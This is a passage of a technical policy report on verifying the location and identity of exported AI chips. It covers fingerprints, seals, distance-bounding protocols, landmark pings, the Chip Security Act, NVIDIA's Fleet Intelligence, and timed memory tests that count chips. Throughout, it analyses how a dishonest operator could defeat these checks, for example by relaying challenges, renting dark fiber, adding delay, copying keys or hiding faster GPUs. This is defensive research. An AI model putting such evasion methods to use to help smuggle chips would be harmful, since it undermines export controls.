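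*Attestation Waves* (Delgado-Lozano, Martínez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem in using a chip's power consumption to identify the program it is running. The paper requires the voltage sensor and its memory to be out of the operating system's reach, because software that controlled the readings could replace them. A regulator reading fingerprints through the operator's driver lacks this protection and has to rely on the seed being unpredictable and the chip being too hard to simulate.

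If those two conditions hold, a fingerprint check adds some protection. An operator with a copied key can do without B, but to pass a fingerprint check the operator must keep B connected and give it several seconds of work each time. At present, a regulator could treat a failed match as a reason to inspect, but not a successful match as proof of identity. Tee and Happel themselves call for larger tests and repeated attempts to break the method before anyone relies on it.

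### Factory records, inspections and seals

The manufacturer can most easily establish which key belongs to which die at the factory, because the operator has not yet handled the chip. NVIDIA already certifies each device identity key, so adding the public keys to a register would cost little. The register would be only as reliable as the manufacturer, which a rival government might not trust, and it would not show where the chips went.

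An inspector can record keys on site instead. If it takes half an hour to move a board to a shielded test machine, get a signed report and put the board back, recording the keys of 10,000 GPUs takes 5,000 hours, or five weeks for 25 inspectors. A group of blockchain projects already sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider physically has certain processors, but the Ritual author concludes that checking processors one by one doesn't scale. On later visits, inspectors can test a random sample. If 1 percent of the GPUs no longer match the record, testing 299 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

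The record becomes less reliable once the inspector leaves. A seal across the server's case keeps it reliable for longer, since the operator has to break the seal to move a GPU or attach probes. Seals are cheap, and those with a random pattern, such as glitter in clear glue, are hard to copy. The inspector photographs the pattern and checks the seal against the photograph at the next visit, much as a verifier compares PUF responses. Most of the cost comes from opening servers for maintenance. If 5 percent of 1,250 servers need opening each year, inspectors have to make about 63 extra visits or let the operator break the seals.

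A seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. If inspections are yearly, an operator that breaks the seal the day after a visit has almost twelve months before anyone finds out. Yearly inspections would deter an operator that fears discovery, but not one that needs only a few months to finish a training run.

A tamper-responding enclosure typically surrounds the hardware with a mesh of fine wires. If someone drills through the mesh, a circuit detects the break and immediately erases a secret key. The circuit needs a battery, because the operator could otherwise cut the power before drilling. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators, which Happel proposed in 2026, among the ways to verify compliance.

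Erasing a key is awkward with NVIDIA's design because the device identity key is stored in fuses, which the alarm doesn't erase. The enclosure therefore needs its own key in battery-powered memory, and the regulator has to require signatures from both the GPU and the enclosure. A break-in would erase the enclosure's key, leaving only the GPU able to sign.

Of the physical protections described here, this is the strongest and the most expensive to operate. Eight H100s can draw 5.6 kilowatts, so the enclosure has to let coolant, power and data through without leaving room for a probe. A false alarm erases the key and puts the server out of service until an inspector comes, and technicians can't replace a failed part without triggering the alarm. A truck can also carry the enclosure away without breaking the mesh, so an intact mesh doesn't show that the server is still in the building where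 the inspector closed the enclosure.

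## Response time as a limit on distance

A relay takes time because the operator has to send the verifier's challenge to another chip and bring back the answer, and no signal travels faster than light. A verifier that times the answer can therefore calculate the maximum distance to the chip that produced it, even if the operator controls every cable in between. Cryptographers call this technique distance bounding.

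### From a time to a distance

Suppose the verifier sends a nonce and receives a correct answer after a time T. If the responder is at a distance d, the two messages together have covered at least 2d. No signal can cover more than cT in that time, where c is the speed of light, so 2d ≤ cT and

d ≤ cT/2.

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 kilometers between the two ends. An answer that arrives after 4 milliseconds came from no more than 600 kilometers away. The nonce has to be unpredictable too, because otherwise a responder could guess it, send the answer early and seem closer than it is.

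The verifier needs only its own clock to time a round trip. IAPS also describes a one-way version, in which the chip sends a message containing the current time. The receiver multiplies the travel time in milliseconds by 200 kilometers, which is about how far light travels through optical fiber in a millisecond. Applying this formula to a round trip without halving the time doubles the calculated distance. The one-way version relies on the chip's clock, so if the operator sets that clock ahead by a millisecond, the message seems to have traveled for a millisecond less and the chip looks 200 kilometers closer.

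The verifier also has to choose what signal speed to assume. The speed of light in fiber gives a tighter bound, 100 kilometers per millisecond of round trip, but an operator can beat it by relaying messages by microwave radio, which travels through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. No signal can beat the vacuum speed, but according to IAPS, many honest chips would fail if the verifier assumed it. After some experiments with real ping times (a ping is a short message sent to measure network delay), IAPS thinks that perhaps more than half of chips close to a server would answer too slowly to prove they are close.

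### Time spent computing

The measured time T also includes the time p that the chip spends producing its answer. The messages travel for only T − p, so the chip is no farther away than c(T − p)/2. Subtracting p gives a tighter bound than cT/2, but the tighter bound is guaranteed only if the chip spends at least p on its answer.

Suppose a manufacturer says that its chips take 5 milliseconds to sign, and an answer arrives after 6 milliseconds. The verifier subtracts 5 and concludes that the chip is within 150 kilometers. If the operator has overclocked the chip to sign in 1 millisecond, however, the messages had 5 milliseconds to travel, and the chip could be 750 kilometers away. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which anyone with access to the key could compute the answer. That time is hard to know for a signature because faster hardware and better software keep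 reducing it, so a cautious verifier subtracts nothing.

Subtracting no signing time from the measured response time is safe, but it loosens the bound on distance. Five milliseconds of signing add 750 kilometers to the bound, so the verifier can't confirm that an honest chip in the building next door is any closer than that.

Parno rejected distance bounding for TPMs in 2008 for this reason. Identification took a TPM half a second or more, long enough for light to travel 75,000 kilometers and back, while no two places on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart. Identification time also varied considerably between brands and on a single TPM, so there was no standard value to subtract from the response time.

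TPMs have not become much faster, judging by the one in Rezabek and colleagues' prototype. The CPU report they timed on Google Cloud was about ten times faster, at 0.05 seconds, but that still allows for a distance of 7,500 kilometers. A verifier in Warsaw could use it to distinguish a chip in Poland from one in Australia, but not from one in Russia.

The table converts various processing times into distance. The first three times are illustrative, and the last two come from the measurements above.

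| What the device does before it answers | Time | Distance added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Combines two stored bits | 1 nanosecond | 15 centimeters |
| Computes a message authentication code | 10 microseconds | 1.5 kilometers |
| Signs, as in the example | 5 milliseconds | 750 kilometers |
| Produces a CPU report on Google Cloud | 50 milliseconds | 7,500 kilometers |
| Signs with a TPM of 2008 | 500 milliseconds or more | 75,000 kilometers or more |

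For a GPU, the regulator could use the average signing time in a benchmark to estimate how many honest chips will pass a given limit. The average would not justify subtracting any signing time from the measured response time, because an operator who signs faster than average could be farther away than the result implies.

### A fast exchange and a slow signature

In 1993 the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum found a way to keep the signature out of the timed part. Adapted to a chip, their protocol works as follows:

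1. The chip picks n random bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them. This can be a hash of the bits and a random number, which fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier picks n random bits of its own, a₁ to aₙ.
3. In round i, the verifier sends aᵢ and starts a timer. The chip immediately replies with bᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ mᵢ, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier stops the timer.
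4. After n rounds, the chip reveals its bits and signs a record of all the challenges and replies.
5. The verifier checks the commitment, the replies and the signature, and calculates the distance from the slowest round.

The time the chip takes to sign doesn't matter, because the verifier times only the rounds. In each round the chip combines two bits, which a simple circuit can do in about a nanosecond.

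Suppose the operator puts a small computer beside the verifier and leaves the chip 2,000 kilometers away. Forwarding a challenge to the chip and returning the reply would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the small computer has to answer by itself. It can guess the reply, which will be right half the time. Or it can query the chip before the round starts, using a guess at aᵢ. From the chip's reply it can work out mᵢ and then answer the real challenge correctly. But the chip will sign the guessed challenge, and the verifier will reject the record unless the guess was right. Either way the operator has an even chance in each round, and its chance of getting through n rounds is

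2^(−n).

That is about one in a thousand for 10 rounds, one in a million for 20 and one in four billion for 32.

The commitment protects against a chip that itself fakes a shorter distance. Without it, a distant chip could send n random replies early, wait for the challenges to arrive, and then report whichever bits made the replies correct.

On a busy network, some honest replies will be late. If the verifier ignores up to k late rounds out of n, the operator can relay k challenges properly and guess the rest, which raises its chance of passing to 2^(−(n − k)). With 40 rounds, of which 20 may be late, that chance is about one in a million.

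Exchanging single bits is useful over short distances, where the time taken to transmit a longer message matters. Over hundreds of kilometers, the verifier could send 128 challenge bits in one packet and get 128 bits back. On a gigabit connection, 128 bits take 0.128 microseconds to transmit, which adds only 19 meters to the distance estimate. The chance of guessing all of them is 2^(−128), so the verifier can repeat the exchange a hundred times with new random bits and use only the fastest result. This removes most of the effect of congestion, since only one exchange in a hundred has to avoid it.

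NVIDIA's GPUs answer an SPDM measurement request with the measurements and the signature in the same message, so the response time includes the time taken to sign. To time the fast exchange separately, the manufacturer would have to add a command for it, and the chip itself would have to produce the replies.

### Distance, mafia and terrorist fraud

Mafia fraud and terrorist fraud, which threatened identity cards, are both relay attacks. In mafia fraud, the distant key holder is honest and unaware of the attack. In terrorist fraud, the key holder helps an accomplice near the verifier but does not hand over the key. Researchers distinguish both from distance fraud, in which a distant key holder acts alone to seem near, for instance by replying before the challenge arrives.

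Brands and Chaum's protocol prevents distance fraud and mafia fraud, but not terrorist fraud. The key holder can tell the accomplice all the bits m before the rounds begin. The accomplice then replies instantly, and the key holder signs the record afterward.

A chip owner who cooperates in a relay is committing terrorist fraud, since the owner wants the verifier to be deceived. But the chip holds the key, and a chip with sound firmware will not reveal its bits early to anyone, including its owner. The owner can therefore do no more than an attacker committing mafia fraud, and the protocol works. It fails if a program on the owner's CPU sends the fast replies, because the owner can run that program next to the verifier and keep the chip somewhere else.

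Some later protocols discourage terrorist fraud by making the fast replies depend on the long-term key, so that an accomplice who could answer every challenge could also work out the key. That risk might deter a person, but it doesn't deter an operator whose accomplice is another of its own computers. An operator that already has a copy of the key doesn't need a relay, because it can put the copy beside the verifier.

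### Landmark servers

A regulator can't have an office near every data center, so proposals for locating AI chips use landmarks, which are servers in known places that challenge a chip and time its answer. Each measurement puts the chip inside a circle around that landmark. If two landmarks are 500 kilometers apart and the chip is within 300 kilometers of both, it must be where the circles overlap, an area 100 kilometers wide and about 330 kilometers long. Landmarks on other sides of the chip can reduce the area further.

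IAPS estimates that this approach is accurate to roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the algorithm and where the landmarks are. Recent algorithms have achieved a median error below 10 kilometers with excellent coverage. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that supports location checks, gives the accuracy as about 50 miles (80 kilometers). To prove that a chip is that close, a landmark has to receive the answer within 0.54 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond signature would take more than nine times as long, so this level of accuracy requires either a fast exchange or subtracting the signing time from the measured time, which is risky.

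Satellite navigation is far more precise than timing, with errors of about 3 to 100 meters, but the chip has to report its own position based on radio signals that the operator can fake. IAPS cites a demonstration that did this for about $200. Satellite signals also don't reach reliably into data centers. Cell towers and Wi-Fi networks can locate a device to within about 50 to 500 meters in cities, but another demonstration fooled such a system for less than $120. With timing, even an operator who controls everything the chip receives can't make a distant chip answer sooner than the speed of light allows.

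### Sources of error

Internet traffic rarely takes a direct path. In an example from IAPS, a packet from Moscow to New York passes through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travels 11,050 kilometers, though the two cities are 7,500 kilometers apart.

Congestion and commercial agreements between networks can affect response time more than distance does. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, but 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. At 150 kilometers per millisecond, the Shanghai time would show only that a server was within 53,400 kilometers of a landmark in Seoul, which is true of every server on Earth.

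To get more useful results, many algorithms estimate a location instead of calculating a strict limit. For instance, landmarks can first time messages to each other to measure how long traffic in the region usually takes. If each millisecond of round trip typically corresponds to 50 kilometers, the algorithm would estimate that a chip answering in 4 milliseconds is about 200 kilometers away. But if the operator rents dark fiber, which is unused cable it can have to itself, there is no congestion and the route is more direct. The chip could then be almost 400 kilometers away and still answer in 4 milliseconds.

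IAPS estimates that one strand of dark fiber from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. That is affordable for a company with a hall full of AI chips, and a company that already leases such a line could add this traffic for almost nothing. The studies of delay-based location that IAPS reviewed generally assume that nobody will do this, so they don't calculate how much an operator could gain.

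An attacker could also take over a landmark and have it report false times. According to IAPS, Jiang and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 kilometers. A landmark close to the chips gives the best accuracy, but if it is in a hostile government's territory, that government's agents can reach it. The regulator should therefore decide which landmarks it trusts before it combines their results, because a single landmark that reports too short a time can make the circle of possible locations too small.

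### Delay can be added but not removed

An operator can delay a chip's answer for as long as it likes, so a slow answer doesn't show how far away the chip is. The chip may be on another continent, or in the next room behind a computer that waits before forwarding messages. A fast answer can prove that the chip is near, because the operator can't make a distant chip look closer than the strict limit allows.

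To prove that a chip is not in a forbidden country, the regulator has to prove that the chip is close to somewhere else. IAPS puts the distance from Seoul to Qingdao, in China, at about 600 kilometers. A chip that answers a landmark in Seoul in less than 4 milliseconds cannot be in Qingdao. An answer that takes 5 milliseconds doesn't rule out Qingdao, but it isn't evidence that the chip is there either, because a chip in Seoul that needs 5 milliseconds to sign would never pass the test.

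Gdansk and Kaliningrad are harder to distinguish because they are only 100 kilometers apart. A landmark in Gdansk would have to receive the chip's answer within 0.67 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad. Even a chip in Gdansk could miss that limit if its traffic went through Warsaw.

IAPS recommends setting a hard limit on response time and treating any chip that exceeds it as possibly being in a restricted place. The regulator can then ask for more pings, request a better connection, or inspect, but should not treat one slow response as proof of smuggling. A sudden change in a chip's usual response time is also worth investigating, though the cause might be a new router.

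Treating response time as a hard limit on distance also removes most of the benefit of adding delay. Extra delay enlarges the circles drawn around the landmarks, but they still contain the chip's real location. Algorithms that convert every delay into a distance are easier to fool, because an operator can slow its answers to some landmarks more than others to push the estimate toward a chosen place. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delays moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Slowing the answers to all landmarks equally is simpler but cruder. If an owner declared that a chip in South Africa was in Canada, the deception would require so much extra delay that the lack of a clear location would itself look suspicious.

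### What the check locates

A timed response locates whatever holds the key. If nobody can copy the device identity key out of a GPU's die, locating the key also locates the die. But if the key is in a TPM or another part that an operator can separate from the processors, the operator can leave that part at the approved address and move the processors elsewhere.

A check that correctly locates the GPU does not show who is using it. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* distinguishes smuggling a chip into China from renting it to a Chinese company over the internet. A rented chip in Malaysia would pass every location check, because it really is in Malaysia. The check also doesn't prevent someone from substituting one job for another, because it can't connect the chip to a particular job.

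The method cannot detect a relay inside a data center either. A detour through 100 meters of fiber adds 200 meters, and so one microsecond, to the round trip. Internet delays commonly vary by a tenth of a millisecond or more, which is at least 100 times as long. If the verifier accepts an answer from any compliant chip, a chip in one server can answer for a chip in another, and the landmark will record the same location for both.

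A landmark inside the building would avoid the internet's delays and might show that a chip is in the same hall, if the chip's own response time varied by less than a microsecond. Distinguishing two GPUs 20 centimeters apart would be harder, because the extra round trip takes only about two nanoseconds. A regulator has to look at the hardware to find out which slot a GPU is in.

### The Chip Security Act

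The Chip Security Act, the American bill on tracking exported chips, has moved away from requiring location checks of this kind. The first U.S. House of Representatives version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from May, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms "that implement location verification". A House redraft in July extended the deadline to one year and listed four kinds of acceptable mechanism. The table adds the weakness that matters most if the chips' owner is dishonest.

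| Option in the July 2025 redraft | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | The owner can move chips between visits |
| Periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure, continuous control of the chips | The company vouches for itself |
| Pings through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware | A chip can answer from anywhere within the distance limit |
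| Another mechanism that the Secretary finds can verify location with significant confidence | Depends on the mechanism |

The redraft does not let the Secretary require location hardware in the chip or a mechanism that could impair the chip's functions, such as a kill switch. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it, including by trying to spoof its location.

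The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker The Lobby. In the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, praised the bill for "implementing location verification", although the audit option involves no timing. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, provided that Congress appropriates the money.

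By November, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defense bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final defense package, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century. Eastland describes the bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the alternatives to pinging seem to have stayed in the bill.

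### The industry's objections

NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first, according to a letter quoted on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's page. They also pointed out that many data centers have no connection to outside networks. Industry groups warned that the requirements would make American chips less competitive.

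The Action Fund replies that NVIDIA has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and that prototypes already run on the H100. Isolated data centers could use audits or certification instead. The Action Fund also argues that companies can't oppose deployment and then cite its absence as evidence that the technology doesn't work. On competition, it expects location checks to increase exports, because the government could allow sales to countries where it now fears smuggling.

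The supporters are right that a chip can answer a ping and that the distance limit follows from physics. But a prototype on an H100 doesn't show how many chips at their declared locations would fail a given limit, or how well a system would work against an operator that has dark fiber. If IAPS is right that a strict limit could fail more than half of nearby chips, a program covering 100,000 chips might produce 50,000 failures to investigate. The industry therefore has reason to ask for large tests, though regulators could run them on exported chips and rely on audits in the meantime. IAPS thinks a software system to detect smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, so a large test need not be expensive.

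NVIDIA has also objected to back doors and kill switches. The Action Fund answers that the bill forbids kill switches, and that the chip's owner would control the location software. Owner control reassures customers, but it is safe for a regulator only if the software just carries messages. Software that forwards a challenge to the chip can add delay, which doesn't help the owner. If the software produces the timed answer itself, the owner can run it wherever a landmark expects the chip to be.

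### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool dates from 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the tool verifies each chip's location and authenticity so that export officials can audit the chips.

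Press accounts differ on who verifies the chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* describes a tool that lets customers verify their own chips for audits by the Commerce Department. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA verifies the chips during those audits. A customer that runs the check itself can choose when to run it and which results to pass on. If NVIDIA or the Commerce Department sends the challenge and times the answer, the customer can only delay the answer or withhold it.

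CBS News and Hindustan Times do not explain how the tool measures location or whether it can detect a relay. To judge how much protection it offers, an auditor would need to know whether the GPU itself produces the timed answer, how far away the landmarks are, and how much processing time the tool subtracts.

NVIDIA also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. TechRadar notes that the company has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures. Visits are also limited by what NVIDIA is allowed to inspect. In December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that NVIDIA had stopped shipments to Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, because NVIDIA could not get permission to open certain boxes at a site.

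Huang also said that NVIDIA can see little of what happens to its chips after the first sale. The company sells them to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud providers, and the servers may change hands again. A smuggler has no reason to install Fleet Intelligence, so a smuggled chip will be missing from the tool's records. An auditor would need a register of chips to notice its absence.

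## Timed computation and simultaneous challenges

A chip can sign a report in milliseconds, so one chip can sign for many others, and a laptop with a copied key can sign for a chip that has left the country. A regulator can make this harder by also demanding work that a laptop couldn't do in time. The regulator sends a random seed, and the chip must run a long calculation from that seed and return the correct answer before a deadline. If the calculation needs nearly all of the chip's memory or processing power, the chip can do little else until it finishes.

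### Pioneer

Computer scientists developed timed calculations to check software on machines without a security chip. *Pioneer*, a 2005 paper by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, describes a program for an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon processor that computes a checksum of its own instructions. The verifier sends a nonce, which the program uses to start the calculation. Malware that has altered the program can still produce the right checksum, but only by redirecting each read of an altered instruction to a saved copy of the original. The extra steps take time, so the answer arrives late.

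Pioneer works only if the verifier knows the exact processor and nobody has overclocked it. The program must also be the fastest way to compute the checksum, which Seshadri and colleagues could not prove. They excluded what they call the proxy attack, in which a faster computer calculates the answer, by assuming that the machine can contact only the verifier, for instance because a cable connects the two. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi note in *Conqueror* that researchers later found ways to defeat Pioneer.

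### SAGE

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to the A100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU. Its program occupies all of the GPU's processors and registers, which leaves no room for malware to run beside it. If the GPU answers correctly and on time, it agrees on a secret key with the verifier, and the checked program then launches the user's job directly.

The verifier runs on the same server as the GPU, in a protected area of the Intel CPU called an SGX enclave. A message between CPU and GPU takes about 500 nanoseconds, so the enclave can time the GPU without irregular network delays. An outside party checks the enclave through ordinary CPU attestation.

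An unmodified program took 0.4941 seconds on average. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, which they estimate an honest GPU would exceed about once in 200 runs. They then added one no-op instruction to the 428-instruction loop. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest run, at 0.4966 seconds, was over the limit.

These runs left out the defense against an attacker who runs an altered program while computing the checksum of an intact copy stored elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the full design rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs, but the GPU then reached only 75 percent of its peak speed, leaving idle time that an attacker could use. Ivanov and colleagues think NVIDIA could fix this with a small change to the hardware.

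SAGE suits a cloud customer better than a regulator, because the enclave runs on the operator's CPU and the design assumes that nobody physically attacks it. An operator who had copied the CPU's attestation key, as Chuang and colleagues did, could fake an enclave and its timings. The time limit is also 2.3 milliseconds above the average time, which is more than enough for a message to travel to another server in the building and back. Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the calculation until this margin is smaller than the network delay.

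### Filling the memory

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of GPU use that don't depend on trusted firmware. In one test, they filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and later sent a nonce at an unpredictable moment. The GPU had to compute a hash that depended on the data and the nonce. When the data was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's own, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer.

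Moving the data is slow, as a simple calculation shows. The SXM version of the H100, the one in most large AI servers, has 80 GB of memory and can read it at up to 3.35 terabytes a second. The table shows how long reading 80 GB from different places would take at each connection's highest speed.

| Where the data is | Speed | Time to read 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| The H100's own memory | 3,350 GB/s | 24 milliseconds |
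| Another GPU in the server, over NVLink | 450 GB/s | 178 milliseconds |
| Another server, over a 400 Gb/s network link | 50 GB/s | 1.6 seconds |

The PCIe card version of the H100 also has 80 GB but reads it at only about 2 terabytes a second, so an honest card would need 40 milliseconds. The regulator therefore has to know which version it is timing.

A 30-millisecond deadline would expose an SXM chip that kept its data on another server. The chip could still fetch about 1.5 GB over the network while reading the rest locally, so the test covers roughly 98 percent of the memory.

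The regulator can avoid sending 80 GB to every chip by sending a short seed from which the chip generates the data, but a chip that can quickly recreate any part of the data doesn't have to store that part. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for small devices. The device computes a long series of values from the seed, each dependent on earlier ones in a pattern that makes a missing value slow to recompute. The verifier then asks for random blocks in quick, timed rounds. If a device has discarded 10 percent of the blocks, 50 rounds will catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent.

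According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), all protocols of this kind up to 2019 assumed that the device could get no outside help. Bursuc and colleagues assume only that the device's connection to a helper is slow, but this assumption does not hold for two GPUs in the same hall.

### Forwarding the seed

A memory test exposes a chip that keeps its data elsewhere, but it does not stop a relay. Chip B can forward a 32-byte seed to chip A, which fills and reads its own memory and returns a 32-byte answer, so the 80 GB never cross the network. Within one building, the detour adds only microseconds to a test that takes tens of milliseconds. Monfared and colleagues accept that an identical GPU may do the work, but a regulator that wants to check chip B cannot.

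Alpay and Alpay claim that their topology certificates close this gap. Like the L40 test, their program times each processor's reads from different parts of the memory and uses the resulting map as a fingerprint. If B forwards the challenge to A, the answer should contain A's map. They rented five GPUs of different models but tested identity on only two, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. A classifier assigned the timings of all 358 processors to the correct GPU. But the two products have different numbers of processors and different caches, so the result does not show that the method could tell two H100s apart.

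The maps are at least stable, with a typical variation of 0.09 clock cycles on the RTX 5090 during six hours at full load. The method can also recognize some chip models by how their processors are grouped. The H200's processors fall into two groups of 66 and the B200's into two groups of 74, while the older V100's do not divide this way.

The certificate contains hashes of the program, its settings and a summary of the timings. These hashes can show that nobody has changed the summary since it was hashed, but not that a GPU produced it. Alpay and Alpay describe no nonce for the timing program, so an operator could replay B's map as easily as an L40's cache pattern. They say the certificates are for cooperative hosts.

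### Challenging every chip at once

A relay works because chip A is free to answer for chip B while B is being tested. If the regulator tests all the declared chips at the same moment, A has to answer its own challenge.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* analyzes the general problem of one computer pretending to be many. Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, two computers can directly prove they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone. Douceur showed that they must be challenged simultaneously, because otherwise one computer can answer the challenges in turn and pass for any number of computers.

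Let p be the time one test takes on a chip of the declared model, and D the deadline. If M chips are available, they can return at most

M × ⌊D/p⌋

correct answers, where ⌊D/p⌋ is D/p rounded down. If D is less than 2p, the number of correct answers can't exceed the number of chips.

Suppose an operator has declared 10,000 H100s but has secretly sold 1,000 of them, after copying their keys to a laptop that signs reports in their place. The regulator sends every chip a memory test that requires 400 passes over 80 GB. The test takes 9.6 seconds, and the deadline is 15 seconds. The remaining 9,000 chips can return only 9,000 correct answers in time, because a chip that ran a second test would not finish until 19.2 seconds.

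Unlike a signature, which takes only milliseconds, a calculation this long leaves more than five seconds for network delays and other work.

Each chip needs a different seed, or one chip could find the answer and share it. The regulator can broadcast a single random number and have each chip hash it with its own identifier to produce its seed. The calculation must also prevent shortcuts across seeds. In Douceur's example puzzle, the solver looks for text to put before and after the seed so that the hash of the combined string ends in a certain number of zeros. A solver can string several seeds together, find one solution and submit it for all of them. The verifier can detect this because the combined strings are identical.

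This test counts chips without identifying them. Bazzi and Konjevod use the term "group distinctness" for the task of finding out how many separate machines are behind a group of identities. The regulator doesn't learn where the chips are, because the deadline leaves enough slack for a signal to travel around the world. If the buyer of the 1,000 missing chips agreed to run the tests, all 10,000 answers would arrive. The test also doesn't reveal which firmware B is running, because B can do the calculation just as quickly with the old release.

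The test also can't show what the chips do the rest of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes checking the declared work by repeating parts of it in a data center that both sides trust. This requires access to the operator's code, which some governments might guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

### Faster chips, faster code and late starts

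Douceur also showed that a computer with several times the resources of the weakest acceptable computer can pass for that many separate computers. The resources of AI chips differ by about this much between generations. Alpay and Alpay measured 178 GiB (191 GB) of memory on a B200 and a reading speed of 6,986 GB a second. A B200 can therefore hold the data for two H100 tests and read all 160 GB in 23 milliseconds, slightly less time than an H100 needs to read its own 80 GB.

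In the 15-second example, a B200 would finish one test in 4.6 seconds and three in 13.7, so the operator could replace the 1,000 missing H100s with 334 undeclared B200s. Shortening the deadline to 10 seconds would limit each B200 to two tests and raise the number of B200s needed to 500. The B200s could spend nearly all their time on a hidden training run and stop for a few seconds when a challenge arrived.

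A regulator can't rule out such a reserve by timing alone. A factory register or a record of the data center's traffic would help. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes taps on every cable that leaves the building. The taps record hashes of the data, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. Seeds sent to a reserve in another building would be in that record, but the taps would not reveal a reserve inside the building.

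Better software can have the same effect as better hardware. Ivanov and colleagues found that their hand-optimized code ran about 230 percent faster than a version from NVIDIA's standard tools. If a regulator had set its deadline using the slower version, an operator with the faster one could answer at least two challenges with each chip. This problem affects memory tests less because no program can read faster than the memory allows, but the regulator should still use the fastest code anyone can write when it measures p.

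Finally, the tests have to start at the same time. If the regulator spread its 10,000 challenges over a minute and gave each chip 15 seconds from the start of its own test, one chip could complete six or seven tests, so roughly 1,500 chips could complete the tests for the whole fleet. The regulator should count the deadline from the moment it sends the seeds, because an operator could claim that some seeds arrived late.

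### The cost of a check

An H100 in the middle of a job has to clear its memory before the test. Copying 80 GB to the server's main memory takes about 1.6 seconds at 50 GB a second, and copying it back takes another 1.6 seconds. Including the test, the interruption lasts 12.8 seconds. For 10,000 chips, that is 36 GPU-hours per check, or 0.015 percent of their time if the regulator checks daily and 0.36 percent if it checks hourly.

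An operator without enough spare main memory would have to stop the job and restart it from the last saved copy. If it saves once an hour, it would lose an average of half an hour of work per check, or 5,000 GPU-hours across the fleet. With daily checks, it would lose about 2 percent of its computing time.

If the chips are all training the same model, testing them together delays the training less than testing them one by one. Chips in a training run constantly wait for each other's results, so pausing one soon stalls the rest. Testing 10,000 chips one by one would stall the job for 36 hours in total, while testing them simultaneously would stall it for 12.8 seconds.

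The regulator could instead require a chip to keep the test data in memory all the time, and could ask for random pieces of it. Douceur notes that storage tests, unlike tests of speed, can continue indefinitely this way, but they leave little room for other work. Monfared and colleagues found that their memory test used almost no extra power and barely slowed a language model running on the same GPU, but it permanently occupied 60 GB. Losing that much memory would seriously limit a working H100, but not a chip that the operator has declared idle.

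The regulator also has to check the answers, since the laptop could send random numbers for the missing chips. In SAGE, a CPU needed between 22 and 102 seconds to verify half a second of GPU work. Repeating all 10,000 memory tests on one H100 would take 27 hours, while repeating a random sample of 100 would take 16 minutes. If 1,000 of the 10,000 answers were false, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be about 0.003 percent.

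### False alarms

GPUs slow down when they get too hot or reach a power limit. A GPU running half a percent slower than usual would miss SAGE's time limit. The fleet test allows a larger slowdown. After clearing its memory, a chip has 13.4 seconds for a calculation that normally takes 9.6, so it passes unless its speed falls below about 72 percent of normal. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would fail an honest operator or pass a dishonest one.

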